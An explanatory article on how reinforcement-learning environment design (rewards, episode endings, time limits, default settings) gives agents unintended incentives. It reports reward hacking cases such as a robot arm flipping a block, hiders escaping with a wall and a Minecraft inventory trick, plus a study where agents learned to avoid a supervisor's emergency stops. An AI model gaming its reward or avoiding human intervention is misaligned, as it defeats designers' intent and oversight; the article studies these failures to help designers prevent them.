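# How environment design choices give learning agents unintended incentives, and how to check for them

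## The task a designer describes and the environment an agent receives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, with a numerical score as its measure of success. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari games, simulated robots that walk, controllers for fusion reactors and, more recently, language models that write code. The designer has a task in mind, but the program interacts only with an environment, which is software that shows it certain things, accepts certain commands and returns a score. The program gets better at whatever raises the score, so if the environment differs from the task, it can learn behaviour that the designer did not intend. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what training optimises as "the reward actually implemented, not the intent imagined by the designer".

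### The loop of observation, action and reward

The agent is the learning program. The environment is everything outside the agent that produces its observations, carries out its actions and scores it, including both the simulated world and the software around the task. By the usual convention, anything the agent cannot change at will is outside it. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the code that computes the score, even if it runs on the same chip as the agent.

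At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment carries out the action and sends back a reward, which is a single number, along with the next observation. An episode is one attempt at the task, from reset to end, and a rollout is the record of its observations, actions and rewards. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and learning consists of changing that rule.

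The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Designers often choose γ for mathematical convenience, since a value below 1 keeps the sum finite when an episode has no natural end, but γ is also part of the task the agent receives. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the best policy depends on γ, and that researchers who work with Atari games train on discounted rewards but report undiscounted ones. The published score therefore differs somewhat from the quantity the agent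 was trained to increase.

In theory, an environment is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. A state includes everything about the present that affects what can happen next, so an agent that observes the state needs no memory. Most agents observe only part of the state. For example, a still frame from a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so two different states can look the same. In such a partially observable process, a policy that uses only the latest observation is generally not the best one, so engineers give agents memory or a stack of recent frames.

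Specifying a task through reward rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward the agent receives. The hypothesis is disputed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines it and recalls earlier examples of preferences that no reward can express if it depends only on the current step. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call for a more nuanced version in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Most problems with environments, though, arise when a reward could have expressed the goal, but the designer wrote a different one or put the right one in the wrong environment.

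### What a designer has to decide

Writing the reward is the part of the job with a name. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls it reward specification and remarks that not all researchers have faced it, because most report results on benchmarks that come with a reward function. It is one decision among many. Wolgast and Nieße (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, who train agents to set the controls of power grids, separate the fixed underlying problem from the engineered environment that represents it. The engineered part covers the observations, the actions, the definition of an episode and the training data as well as the reward, and for the grid problem alone they list fifteen design variables. Agents that work through software, language models above all, bring further choices. Leaving the reward formula aside,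 a designer has to settle:

- the observations: which quantities reach the agent, in what form, and how much of the past comes with them
- the actions: what the agent can do, and at what level (a joint angle or a motor force, a menu of moves or a full command line)
- the step length: how much time passes between one decision and the next
- the start states: where episodes begin, and how much that varies
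- the endings: which events belong to the task and end the episode (termination), and which limits cut it off from outside (truncation)
- the training levels: the maps, problems or data on which the agent practises
- the grader: the code, model or person that turns behaviour into a score
- the software permissions: which files, programs and network connections the agent can reach
- the written instructions, for an agent that reads

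Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied choices like these one at a time on simulated walking creatures and found that even those that look like technicalities affected the results. A two-legged walker that always began training in nearly the same pose scored about 2,459 when tested from that pose, but under 10 when the experimenters drew its starting joint angles from the full range. A walker that had trained on the full range scored 585 on the same test.

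The choice of actions had a subtler effect. The reward had always included a bonus for staying upright, but agents that commanded joint angles instead of torques (twisting forces) could easily collect it by settling on one constant set of angles and standing still. Reda and colleagues caution that they used simple creatures and a single learning algorithm, so the sizes of these effects will not carry over to other settings. Learned behavior will probably still depend on these design choices.

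Sometimes a software default changes the task without anyone deciding to change it. Castro examined what the standard software for training agents on Atari games does between the game and the agent. It repeats each action for four frames and gives the agent a stack of four processed screens. The usual setup also clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent receives 1 whether the game awards 1 point or 1,000. In games with several lives, an option ends the episode whenever the player loses one. Two popular software libraries leave that option off by default and two others leave it on, so two researchers can train on the same game and give their agents different tasks. Castro is concerned with whether research results are comparable, not whether agents find exploits, but such defaults also change which behavior is rewarded, and descriptions of the game don't mention them.

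### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a designer wants a robot to learn to walk to its charging dock. The designer describes the robot as standing in a narrow corridor, with the dock 20 steps ahead and an open pit 2 steps behind, and says it should reach the dock promptly without falling into the pit.

In the implementation, the corridor is a row of 23 cells numbered from −2 to 20. The robot starts in cell 0 and has two actions, moving up one cell or down one cell. The episode ends when it reaches either end cell. The robot receives a reward at each step, and the designer still has to choose the reward values.

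| The designer's description | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|
| The robot stands in a corridor | The number 0 |
| It can walk forward or back | Two action codes |
| The charging dock, 20 steps ahead | The number 20, some reward, and the end of the episode |
| The open pit, 2 steps behind | The number −2, some reward, and the end of the episode |
| "Promptly" | Nothing, unless there is a cost per step, a time limit or a γ below 1 |
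| "Without falling in" | Nothing, except through the reward at −2 and whatever the ending cuts off |

A direct walk to the dock produces the observations 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20, with twenty rewards. A walk into the pit produces 0, −1, −2, with two rewards. If the designer swapped the words "dock" and "pit" in the notes, neither rollout would change. The observations and rewards don't represent falling, damage or danger, or the fact that reaching the dock is the goal. For the agent, an ending is the moment after which no more rewards arrive. The two cells differ only in how far away they are and what rewards they give, and some ordinary choices of reward make the pit the more rewarding destination.

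A language model in the same corridor might avoid the pit from its first episode if the designer described the scene in text. The word "pit" would be part of its observations, and the model would already have learned many associations with that word from human writing. But the rewards would be the same as before, and if they favoured the pit, further training would push the model towards it.

### The agent's perspective

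The agent's perspective consists of the observations, actions and scores that the implemented environment gives the agent, together with what it has already learned. To take up this perspective, a designer sets aside the task description and asks what could be learned from the numbers alone. The term does not imply that the agent is conscious.

It also doesn't require the agent to want reward. Castro defines an agent as a process that interacts with an environment and produces a policy. In many methods, the reward goes only to the part of that process that adjusts the policy, so the policy may never receive it as an input. In the gradient methods that Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, roughly, each update makes an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. After enough updates, highly rewarded behaviour is common, whether or not anything inside the network represents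 reward.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, makes the same point about agents that played the dungeon game NetHack for score. Many of them stayed in the early levels killing monsters instead of pursuing the game's real goal. The agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable", and nothing in their feedback could have taught them that it was. A more capable agent may well learn how its grader works. That knowledge then becomes part of its perspective and widens the range of behaviours it can find, but an agent can learn unintended behaviour without it.

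### Reward hacking and its two sources

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend, and an exploit is a particular behaviour or submission that does this. Many researchers use "specification gaming" to mean the same thing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes the two, using "reward hacking" for behaviour during training and "specification gaming" for similar behaviour once a model is in use.

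*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a clear example in which designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face at moments when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

There is also a formal definition, which Skalse and colleagues published in 2022 and *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarises. Call the reward in use the proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Let P(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the proxy, and T(π) its expected return under the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

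P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

For the Lego arm, π could be a policy that stacks the block properly one time in ten and otherwise earns nothing, and π′ a policy that flips the block every time. The standard is strict, because one such pair is enough for a reward function to fail it, even if training would never produce that pair. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most practical reward functions fail it to some degree.

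Dharna and colleagues sort exploits by where the fault lies. The Lego arm did nothing its designers thought impossible, but its score rewarded the wrong thing. In other cases the score is sound, but the environment permits more than the designer intended. For example, a 2020 hide-and-seek game by Baker and colleagues rewarded hiders for staying hidden. The first version of the playing field had no edge, so the hiders always won by using their head start to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever.

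The boundary between these sources is blurred because the score and the environment together define the task, and a designer can often fix a problem in one by changing the other. A fence around the hide-and-seek field would stop agents from running away, and so would deducting points for leaving it. If the corridor robot keeps ending up in the pit, the designer can lower the reward at −2 or put up a railing. Dharna and colleagues classify the boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race as a case of a flawed score, but they also think a different course layout would probably have prevented the circling.

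*Detecting Proxy Gaming* instead uses six categories, with separate ones for bugs in the environment and for interference with the reward mechanism. The simpler split is useful mainly for choosing a repair. A flawed score usually calls for a new reward, and an over-permissive environment for a bug fix or a constraint that the designer had left unstated. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that developers of reasoning models have had to patch both as new hacks turned up. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. In the hide-and-seek example, checking only the reward would have missed the problem.

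## Why designers miss what an agent will find

The designer of the corridor can read the list of cells and rewards and still picture a pit. People bring a lot of knowledge to any task, mostly without noticing, and find it hard to judge what the task would be like without it. An experiment with video games gives some idea of how much they rely on that knowledge.

### A video game with its meaning removed

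In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a browser game in which a figure has to fetch a key and then reach a door. Ladders connect the platforms, and the game restarts if the figure touches an enemy, lands on spikes or falls off the bottom. The only reward is one point at the door. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. Nobody told them the goal, but they finished in 1.8 minutes on average.

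The experimenters then altered the game, usually by redrawing it, to remove one kind of prior knowledge at a time. The goal, the reward and the shortest route stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Knowledge it takes away | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | How to use familiar objects | 3.6 | 6 |
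| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | What each object means | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | Where one can walk and climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Coins and ice cream in place of enemies and spikes, fire in place of ladders | What each object means (now misleading) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | That similar things behave similarly | 7.6 | 14.8 |
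| Decoy blocks on every space | Which things are objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues hidden together | All of the visual knowledge above | 20 | 40 |

With plain blocks, players could no longer tell that they should get the key first. Only 42 of the 120 reached the key before the door, while nearly everyone did in the original. In the last version, so many people gave up that the experimenters raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could solve it only by memorising it. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, since people who quit have no finishing time.

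The full game was too hard for the learning agents of 2018, so the comparison between people and an agent uses a smaller game. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version with the meaningful pictures replaced and needed two minutes and about 6,500 presses. An agent that received an internal bonus for curiosity needed about 4 million actions on either version. It had no prior knowledge of princesses or ladders, so replacing the pictures didn't slow it down.

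The agent did have one useful assumption built in. It took nearly twice as long when the experimenters made similar things look different. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears. Their averages also cover only training runs that succeeded, five for each version.

These results don't measure how a pretrained model would do. The 4 million figure is for an agent that started with no prior knowledge. Today's language models, many of which also learn from images, would presumably recognise a key and a door, so hiding the pictures might slow them down much as it slowed people. It should still hold that the same environment can be a very different problem depending on what the player already knows.

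Even an agent that starts with human knowledge can stray from the intended path, as a later section discusses. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2022 case in which an agent learned Minecraft from videos of people playing, then trained further with rewards for obtaining items. It found that clicking an item in the recipe book and quickly closing the inventory made the item appear in the inventory. The agent couldn't use the item, but the reward code counted it as obtained. A version that had learned only from the opening minutes of human games, when players make their basic tools properly, didn't pick up the trick.

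Prior knowledge can also stop people from finding rewards. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed players a robot and a princess and hid rewards in unmarked places. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A designer who tests an environment by playing it is in a somewhat similar position. The designer knows about the deliberate rewards but not the accidental ones, and may never come across those by playing sensibly. An agent that takes 4 million actions has many more chances to find them than a person who takes 3,000.

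### The curse of knowledge

Designers might try to set their knowledge aside and predict what an agent would do without it. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) studied a similar task, predicting the judgments of people who know less, and found that well-informed people can't fully ignore what they know. They called this the curse of knowledge.

Their formal model concerns forecasts of some quantity X. Let I₀ be the information that a less-informed person has, and I₁ a larger set that includes it. The less-informed person's best forecast is E(X | I₀), the expected value of X given I₀. Someone who holds I₁ and wants to predict that forecast should also answer E(X | I₀) and ignore everything else. The model allows the answer to drift towards what the better-informed person knows:

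prediction = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

At w = 0 there is no bias, and at w = 1 people act as if everyone knew what they know. Suppose forecasters expected a company to earn $3 a share and it earned $4. Someone with w = 0.4 who knows the outcome would guess that the forecasters had predicted $3.40.

In the experiment, 51 business students forecast the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from analysts' reports. Other students saw the same reports with the true 1980 figure filled in, and earned money for guessing the first group's average forecast. Their guesses leaned towards the true figure. The guesses of students who hadn't seen the figure did not, so seeing it seems to have caused the lean.

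One report shows how this might happen. It said that an acquisition had lowered a company's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would probably matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. The remark about the acquisition looks like an obvious clue to anyone who knows about the rise, but other readers have no particular reason to pick it out.

Paying people for accuracy did not remove the bias. Telling them the right answer after each guess did not reduce it, though only 13 people received that feedback. Trading in a market cut the bias by about half. Camerer and colleagues think this was because the less biased traders acted somewhat more often.

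Applying the result to environment design is an inference. The experiment studied people predicting other people's forecasts, and an agent differs from a badly informed person in more than what it knows. But a designer trying to take the agent's perspective has a similar task. If the parallel holds, asking designers to be careful won't be enough.

Hindsight may make it harder for designers to learn from mistakes. Camerer and colleagues connect the curse of knowledge to people's tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that they could have predicted it, and they argue that this gets in the way of learning from experience. The exploit in which hiders ran off with a wall seems obvious once someone has described it, so a designer who hears about it may be too confident about spotting the next one.

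### Experts who misjudge their own rewards

Designers also make mistakes that have little to do with what the agent knows. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which meant writing a reward, training an agent, looking at the result and editing the reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes this as common practice among experts, but it cites the 2023 paper for the claim, so it adds little independent evidence.

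The test environment was a small grid called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and can't eat while thirsty. It counts as hungry at any step unless it has just eaten. The aim is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

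A reward function in this grid assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The simplest correct choice gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, which here could mean some reward for not being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues first tested whether a reward function that works in one training set-up also works in others. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, measured how long the agents stayed fed, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates). The rankings of the reward functions hardly agreed across set-ups. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that is 1 when they match and near 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.04 and 0.12.

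Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects in a smaller test with 107 reward functions. One of them gave an average score of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it does well in the set-up its designer used but worse than an alternative across the wider range of set-ups. A designer who sees an agent succeed may therefore have learned that the reward works with that algorithm and those settings, but not much about whether it describes the task.

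The experimenters then watched 30 people choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Each person had an hour, and the top ten earned a $10 bonus. The participants came from four American research universities and had either worked with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it; most were doctoral students. The first 12 struggled so much on a six-by-six grid that the experimenters cut it to four-by-four for everyone else.

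The experimenters computed the best policy under each submitted reward and the best policy under the simple correct reward, then compared how long each kept the agent fed. Using the best policy meant that any failure came from the reward rather than from poor training. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed in at least some layouts, even though they had only four reward values to choose.

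One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best (a reward of 1), being both is worst (−1), and being hungry but not thirsty is fairly good (0.3). Under that reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent can collect 0.3 at nearly every step there. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and it then loses 1 for each step back to the water while hungry and thirsty.

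The values rank the states as the participant intended, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so a mildly good state that is easy to stay in can outweigh a very good one that takes effort to reach. Most participants (83%) ranked states in this way, while 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One person noticed the problem and said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for the same person gives that state a reward of 0.5.

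They also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards, counting only those who tried several reward functions and whose final one worked in the easiest layout. They replaced each participant's algorithm and settings with standard ones, and counted overfitting if an earlier reward beat the final one by a wide margin on any of three algorithms. This shows that people often dropped a reward that would have done better in a different set-up. It is less clear whether the final reward did better in their own set-up, so the 68% is weaker evidence than the 53%.

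Both numbers come from one artificial task and an hour's work, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that using a single domain is a limitation. People with more time, or with a project of their own, might do better. But real tasks are usually harder to score than this one, which had an exact measure of success. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a later tool, a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between possible behaviours, though it can mislead if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes. Some sanity checks, described in a later section, need no training.

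### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Most real tasks, unlike Hungry Thirsty, have unwritten rules. Dharna and colleagues argue that designers often expect a model to approach a task roughly as a person would, so they leave out constraints that a person would respect without being told. But the agent is bound only by the constraints that someone has implemented.

A fusion experiment published in 2022 is a clear example. Researchers trained an agent to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a reactor. The agent kept the plasma stable partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, said a human engineer would have known not to do this. The plasma physicists were impressed, but asked the team not to use that controller again because they feared it would break something.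 The team removed those coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it successfully.

The physicists already had the relevant knowledge, but the environment didn't include it. This fits the curse of knowledge quite well, since experts can easily forget to write down a rule they all take for granted. But Dharna and colleagues based their explanation on past cases. They did not test it by, for example, asking designers beforehand which behaviours they expected and comparing the answers with what agents did.

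In another of their cases, the designer was surprised because he didn't know enough about what his simulator permitted, not because he had left something obvious unsaid. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn ran a search program that assembled virtual optics experiments. He assumed that the equipment he allowed could produce entangled quantum states of at most nine dimensions, but the program found one with ten. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know. The surprise was welcome and led to new physics, but a designer can miss a harmful exploit for the same reason.

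Of the collection's 26 accounts, 16 are new and come first-hand from the scientists involved. The cases come from games, robotics, physics and language models, which is good evidence that the failure recurs in very different settings. They can't show how often it happens, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being surprising. Environments where training went as planned wouldn't qualify, but dull exploits probably go unreported too, so the collection could make exploits seem more or less common than they are. To estimate a rate, someone would have to pick environments without knowing how training in them had gone, then count how many had exploits.

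## Episode endings, time limits and resets

Every episode has to end, if only so that the software can reset the environment and let the agent try again. The stopping rule also determines which later rewards the agent can still collect, so it affects which behaviour earns the most reward, an effect that is easy to overlook.

### What an ending is worth

An agent receives no rewards after an episode ends, so its return from that point on is exactly zero, whatever the ending represents in the designer's description. Ending the episode therefore lowers the agent's return if continuing would have earned a positive total reward, and raises it if that total would have been negative.

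In the corridor, suppose the designer wants the robot to be prompt and so gives −1 for every step, along with +10 for reaching the dock and −5 for falling into the pit. Without discounting, the two direct routes return:

dock: 20 × (−1) + 10 = −10

pit: 2 × (−1) − 5 = −7

The best policy is to jump into the pit. The designer made the dock worth 15 points more than the pit, but reaching the dock takes 18 more steps, and each step subtracts a point.

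A dock reward above 13, a pit penalty of more than 8, or a step cost below about 0.83 would reverse this. These thresholds apply only to this corridor. If the dock were 40 steps away, its reward would have to exceed 33. The starting cell matters too. From cell 2, the dock returns −8 and the pit −9, so a designer who tested from there would see the robot walk to its charger. Another common response is to add rewards for moving closer to the goal. The next section covers these rewards, which have problems of their own.

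Suppose the designer instead gives the robot +1 for every step it stays active, keeps the +10 at the dock and sets γ to 0.99. Now the robot can walk to the dock or pace between two cells forever:

dock: (1 + γ + … + γ¹⁹) + 10γ¹⁹ ≈ 18.2 + 8.3 ≈ 26.5

pacing: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100

The robot has no incentive to finish unless reaching the dock gives a reward of more than 99. The designer's fix stops the jumping, but it also results in a robot that never charges.

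Changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 adds 2 at every step. In a task that never ends, this would add 2/(1 − γ) = 200 to the return of every policy without changing their ranking. When episodes can end, the agent's behaviour determines how many times it collects the extra 2, so the same change can reverse the ranking.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes both effects in Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A reward of 1 for each step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score, even though the reward has nothing to do with bricks, because the agent has to keep hitting the ball to stay alive. If the rewards are negative, the agent tries to end the episode as fast as it can.

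### The same bias when the reward is learned

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, so the designer doesn't have to write a reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found that episode endings can also distort this kind of training. It studied methods in which a classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The discriminator's output, D, is high for steps that look like the expert's, and the agent gets more reward for those steps.

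Designers still have to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. One common choice, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so it works like the survival bonus in the corridor. Another, log(D), is always negative, so it works like the step cost.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the first problem in an environment with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy returns to state 1 once before finishing, so it takes four steps instead of two. Even if the discriminator gives the backward step a reward of zero, the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 twice and collects the reward each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns more only if that reward is less than about 2% of the reward for the final step. A fully trained discriminator would make it about 63% of the final reward, so the agent earns more by taking the detour.

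They also froze an untrained discriminator so that it output 0.5 for every input. The agent then received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it drops too low, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. It also outscored behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly to reproduce the expert's actions. A researcher who saw only the score could easily credit the imitation method for behaviour that the agent had learned from the way episodes end.

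A third formula can give rewards of either sign, but agents still commonly learn to end episodes early instead of imitating. Early in training, the discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative.

The correction uses an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. Textbooks also describe endings this way, but they give the absorbing state a reward of zero. Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the discriminator learn that reward from both the expert's episodes and the agent's. Endings that the expert also reaches can then earn more reward than endings that only the agent reaches.

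They tested the new method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. An agent with the always-positive formula and no absorbing state failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, while the new method learned quickly. The new method's published algorithm also uses the formula that can take either sign, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of the endings. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes a practical drawback of the correction, which turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra software around the environment.

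A designer who writes rewards by hand can make the same fix. If the corridor robot keeps receiving +1 per step after it docks, but nothing after it falls, docking is worth about 108 and pacing is still worth 100.

Burda and colleagues instead removed the end-of-episode signal. Their agents earned reward for reaching situations they couldn't yet predict. When an agent died, the game put it back at the start, and the learning algorithm treated this as an ordinary step, so dying had the same value as returning to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the opening many times and could predict it.

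This would also fix both versions of the corridor. Suppose either end cell sends the robot back to cell 0 and rewards keep accumulating, with γ = 0.99:

| Behaviour, repeated forever | −1 per step | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the dock | −54.6 | 145.4 |
| Pace between two cells | −100 | 100 |
| Jump into the pit | −348.7 | −148.7 |

The dock is now the best choice in both columns, but the task has changed to reaching the dock as often as possible. That happens to suit this designer but wouldn't suit one whose robot gets a single attempt.

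### Time limits

Many episodes end only because they reach a step limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) examines what goes wrong when the learning algorithm treats this cut-off like any other ending.

Many algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return the agent can expect from state s onwards. After a step that earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, the algorithm moves V(s) towards a target:

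at a termination: r

at a truncation, or at any ordinary step: r + γV(s′)

Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. At a termination, no more rewards follow, so the second term disappears. At a truncation, more rewards would have followed if the software had not stopped the episode, and V(s′) estimates them.

Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step of a task that has no natural end, with γ = 0.99. Every state is worth 100. If the software records the time limit as a termination, a state with 50 steps left appears to be worth only

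(1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 39.5

The missing 60.5 is 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, the discounted value of the rewards after the cut-off. If the agent visits the same state early in a long episode, the state appears to be worth nearly 100. An agent that can't observe the time remaining can't tell early visits from late ones, so its estimate settles at some average. That average also shifts during training. As a walking robot improves, it falls less and reaches the time limit more often, and Pardo and colleagues think this explains why ordinary agents on some tasks start well and then stop improving.

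The right remedy depends on whether the deadline is part of the task:

| | The deadline belongs to the task | The limit is only a training convenience |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | The best result by the deadline | Behaviour that works indefinitely |
| Remedy | Include the remaining time in the observations | Bootstrap at the cut-off |
| Target at the limit | r | r + γV(s′) |

One of their small examples shows why an agent with a real deadline may need to know how much time is left. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 at every remaining step. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last step, but an agent that can't tell which step is last does best by never jumping.

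In another example, three agents learned on the same small grid with the same rewards. One corner had a goal worth 50 and the opposite corner had a goal worth 20. Each move subtracted 1 from the reward, and an episode lasted at most three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. The agent that could observe the remaining time stayed put when both goals were out of reach. The agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off headed for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the grid, which is the best policy if there is no real deadline.

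Pardo and colleagues then ran a standard algorithm, PPO, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. They report that including the time substantially improved performance and stability, especially without discounting, where the ordinary version often became unstable. On Hopper, the agent that received the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit. This gained some distance, and the fall afterwards was not penalized because the episode was over. This behaviour is correct if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but a designer who wanted a robot that keeps hopping would call it an exploit.

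For that designer, bootstrapping worked much better. With it, an agent trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a task where the agent pushes a cube to one target after another, training episodes lasted 50 steps and tests lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off reached far more targets than the standard one.

Agents often do reasonably well without either remedy, which Pardo and colleagues attribute to long time limits, strong discounting or observations that happen to reveal the time. Bootstrapping depends on V(s′) being a decent estimate, so training has to cover enough of the states beyond the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues therefore suggest varying the start states.

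Another option is to run the episode for longer, which requires more simulation. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how many extra steps are needed when rewards are limited in size. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, another 459 steps bring the missing part of the return below 1. Some newer software builds in the distinction between termination and truncation. For example, *rl-triton* (2026), a library that speeds up these calculations, gives terminated steps a future value of zero and requires a separate value for truncated ones, but the designer still has to label each ending correctly.

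Mislabelling can also teach an agent to avoid being stopped by a person. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained agents under a supervisor who could trigger an emergency stop. In one test, they took a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft and continued its training with the added reward fixed at zero, which should have left the policy unchanged. But when the software recorded each stop as a termination, the policy shifted towards avoiding stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. They explain that a termination cuts off all the reward the policy could still have earned, so it acts as an unintended penalty. They solve this by recording the stop as a truncation and stating any penalty explicitly.

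Rewarding an agent only for avoiding interventions is a poor substitute for rewarding the task. An earlier method did this, and when the supervisor intervened only if the craft descended too fast near the ground, the agent learned to stay away from the ground.

### Losing a life in an Atari game

In Atari games with several lives, an episode can end when the player loses a life or when the game is over. The first published results on the standard set of games, in 2013, used episodes that lasted the whole game. In 2015, the learning program DQN was trained on episodes that ended at each lost life but tested on whole games.

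*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) calls ending the episode at a lost life essential for matching DQN's results. Nearly all the games give only positive rewards, so this effectively trains the agent to avoid losing a life above all else. This is the same survival effect as in the corridor, and here it usually matches what a player would want. Still, the designer has added some knowledge of the game to the environment without changing the reward.

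This knowledge isn't always accurate. A player who loses a life continues from roughly the same position with the score intact, but the agent is trained as if it could earn no further reward. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) remarks that this makes agents averse to risk. Its agents learned partly from a human expert who had played on after losing lives, so their episodes did not end when they lost a life. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a widely used software library, reports that ending episodes when a life is lost improves scores in some simpler games. It also cites earlier work in which this rule hurt performance elsewhere, because the agent can't learn the actual consequences of losing a life.

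*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that agents often have trouble learning why lives matter if episodes end only when the game is over. It still recommends this setup, partly to keep game-specific hints out of the environment.

The field hasn't settled on whether losing a life should end an episode. Castro found that this option is off by default in Gymnasium and Dopamine and on by default in Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL. CleanRL uses Stable Baselines3's code for this, so their defaults aren't independent choices. When Castro trained DQN with the option on and off, with five runs of each setting, the difference in measured performance could be large.

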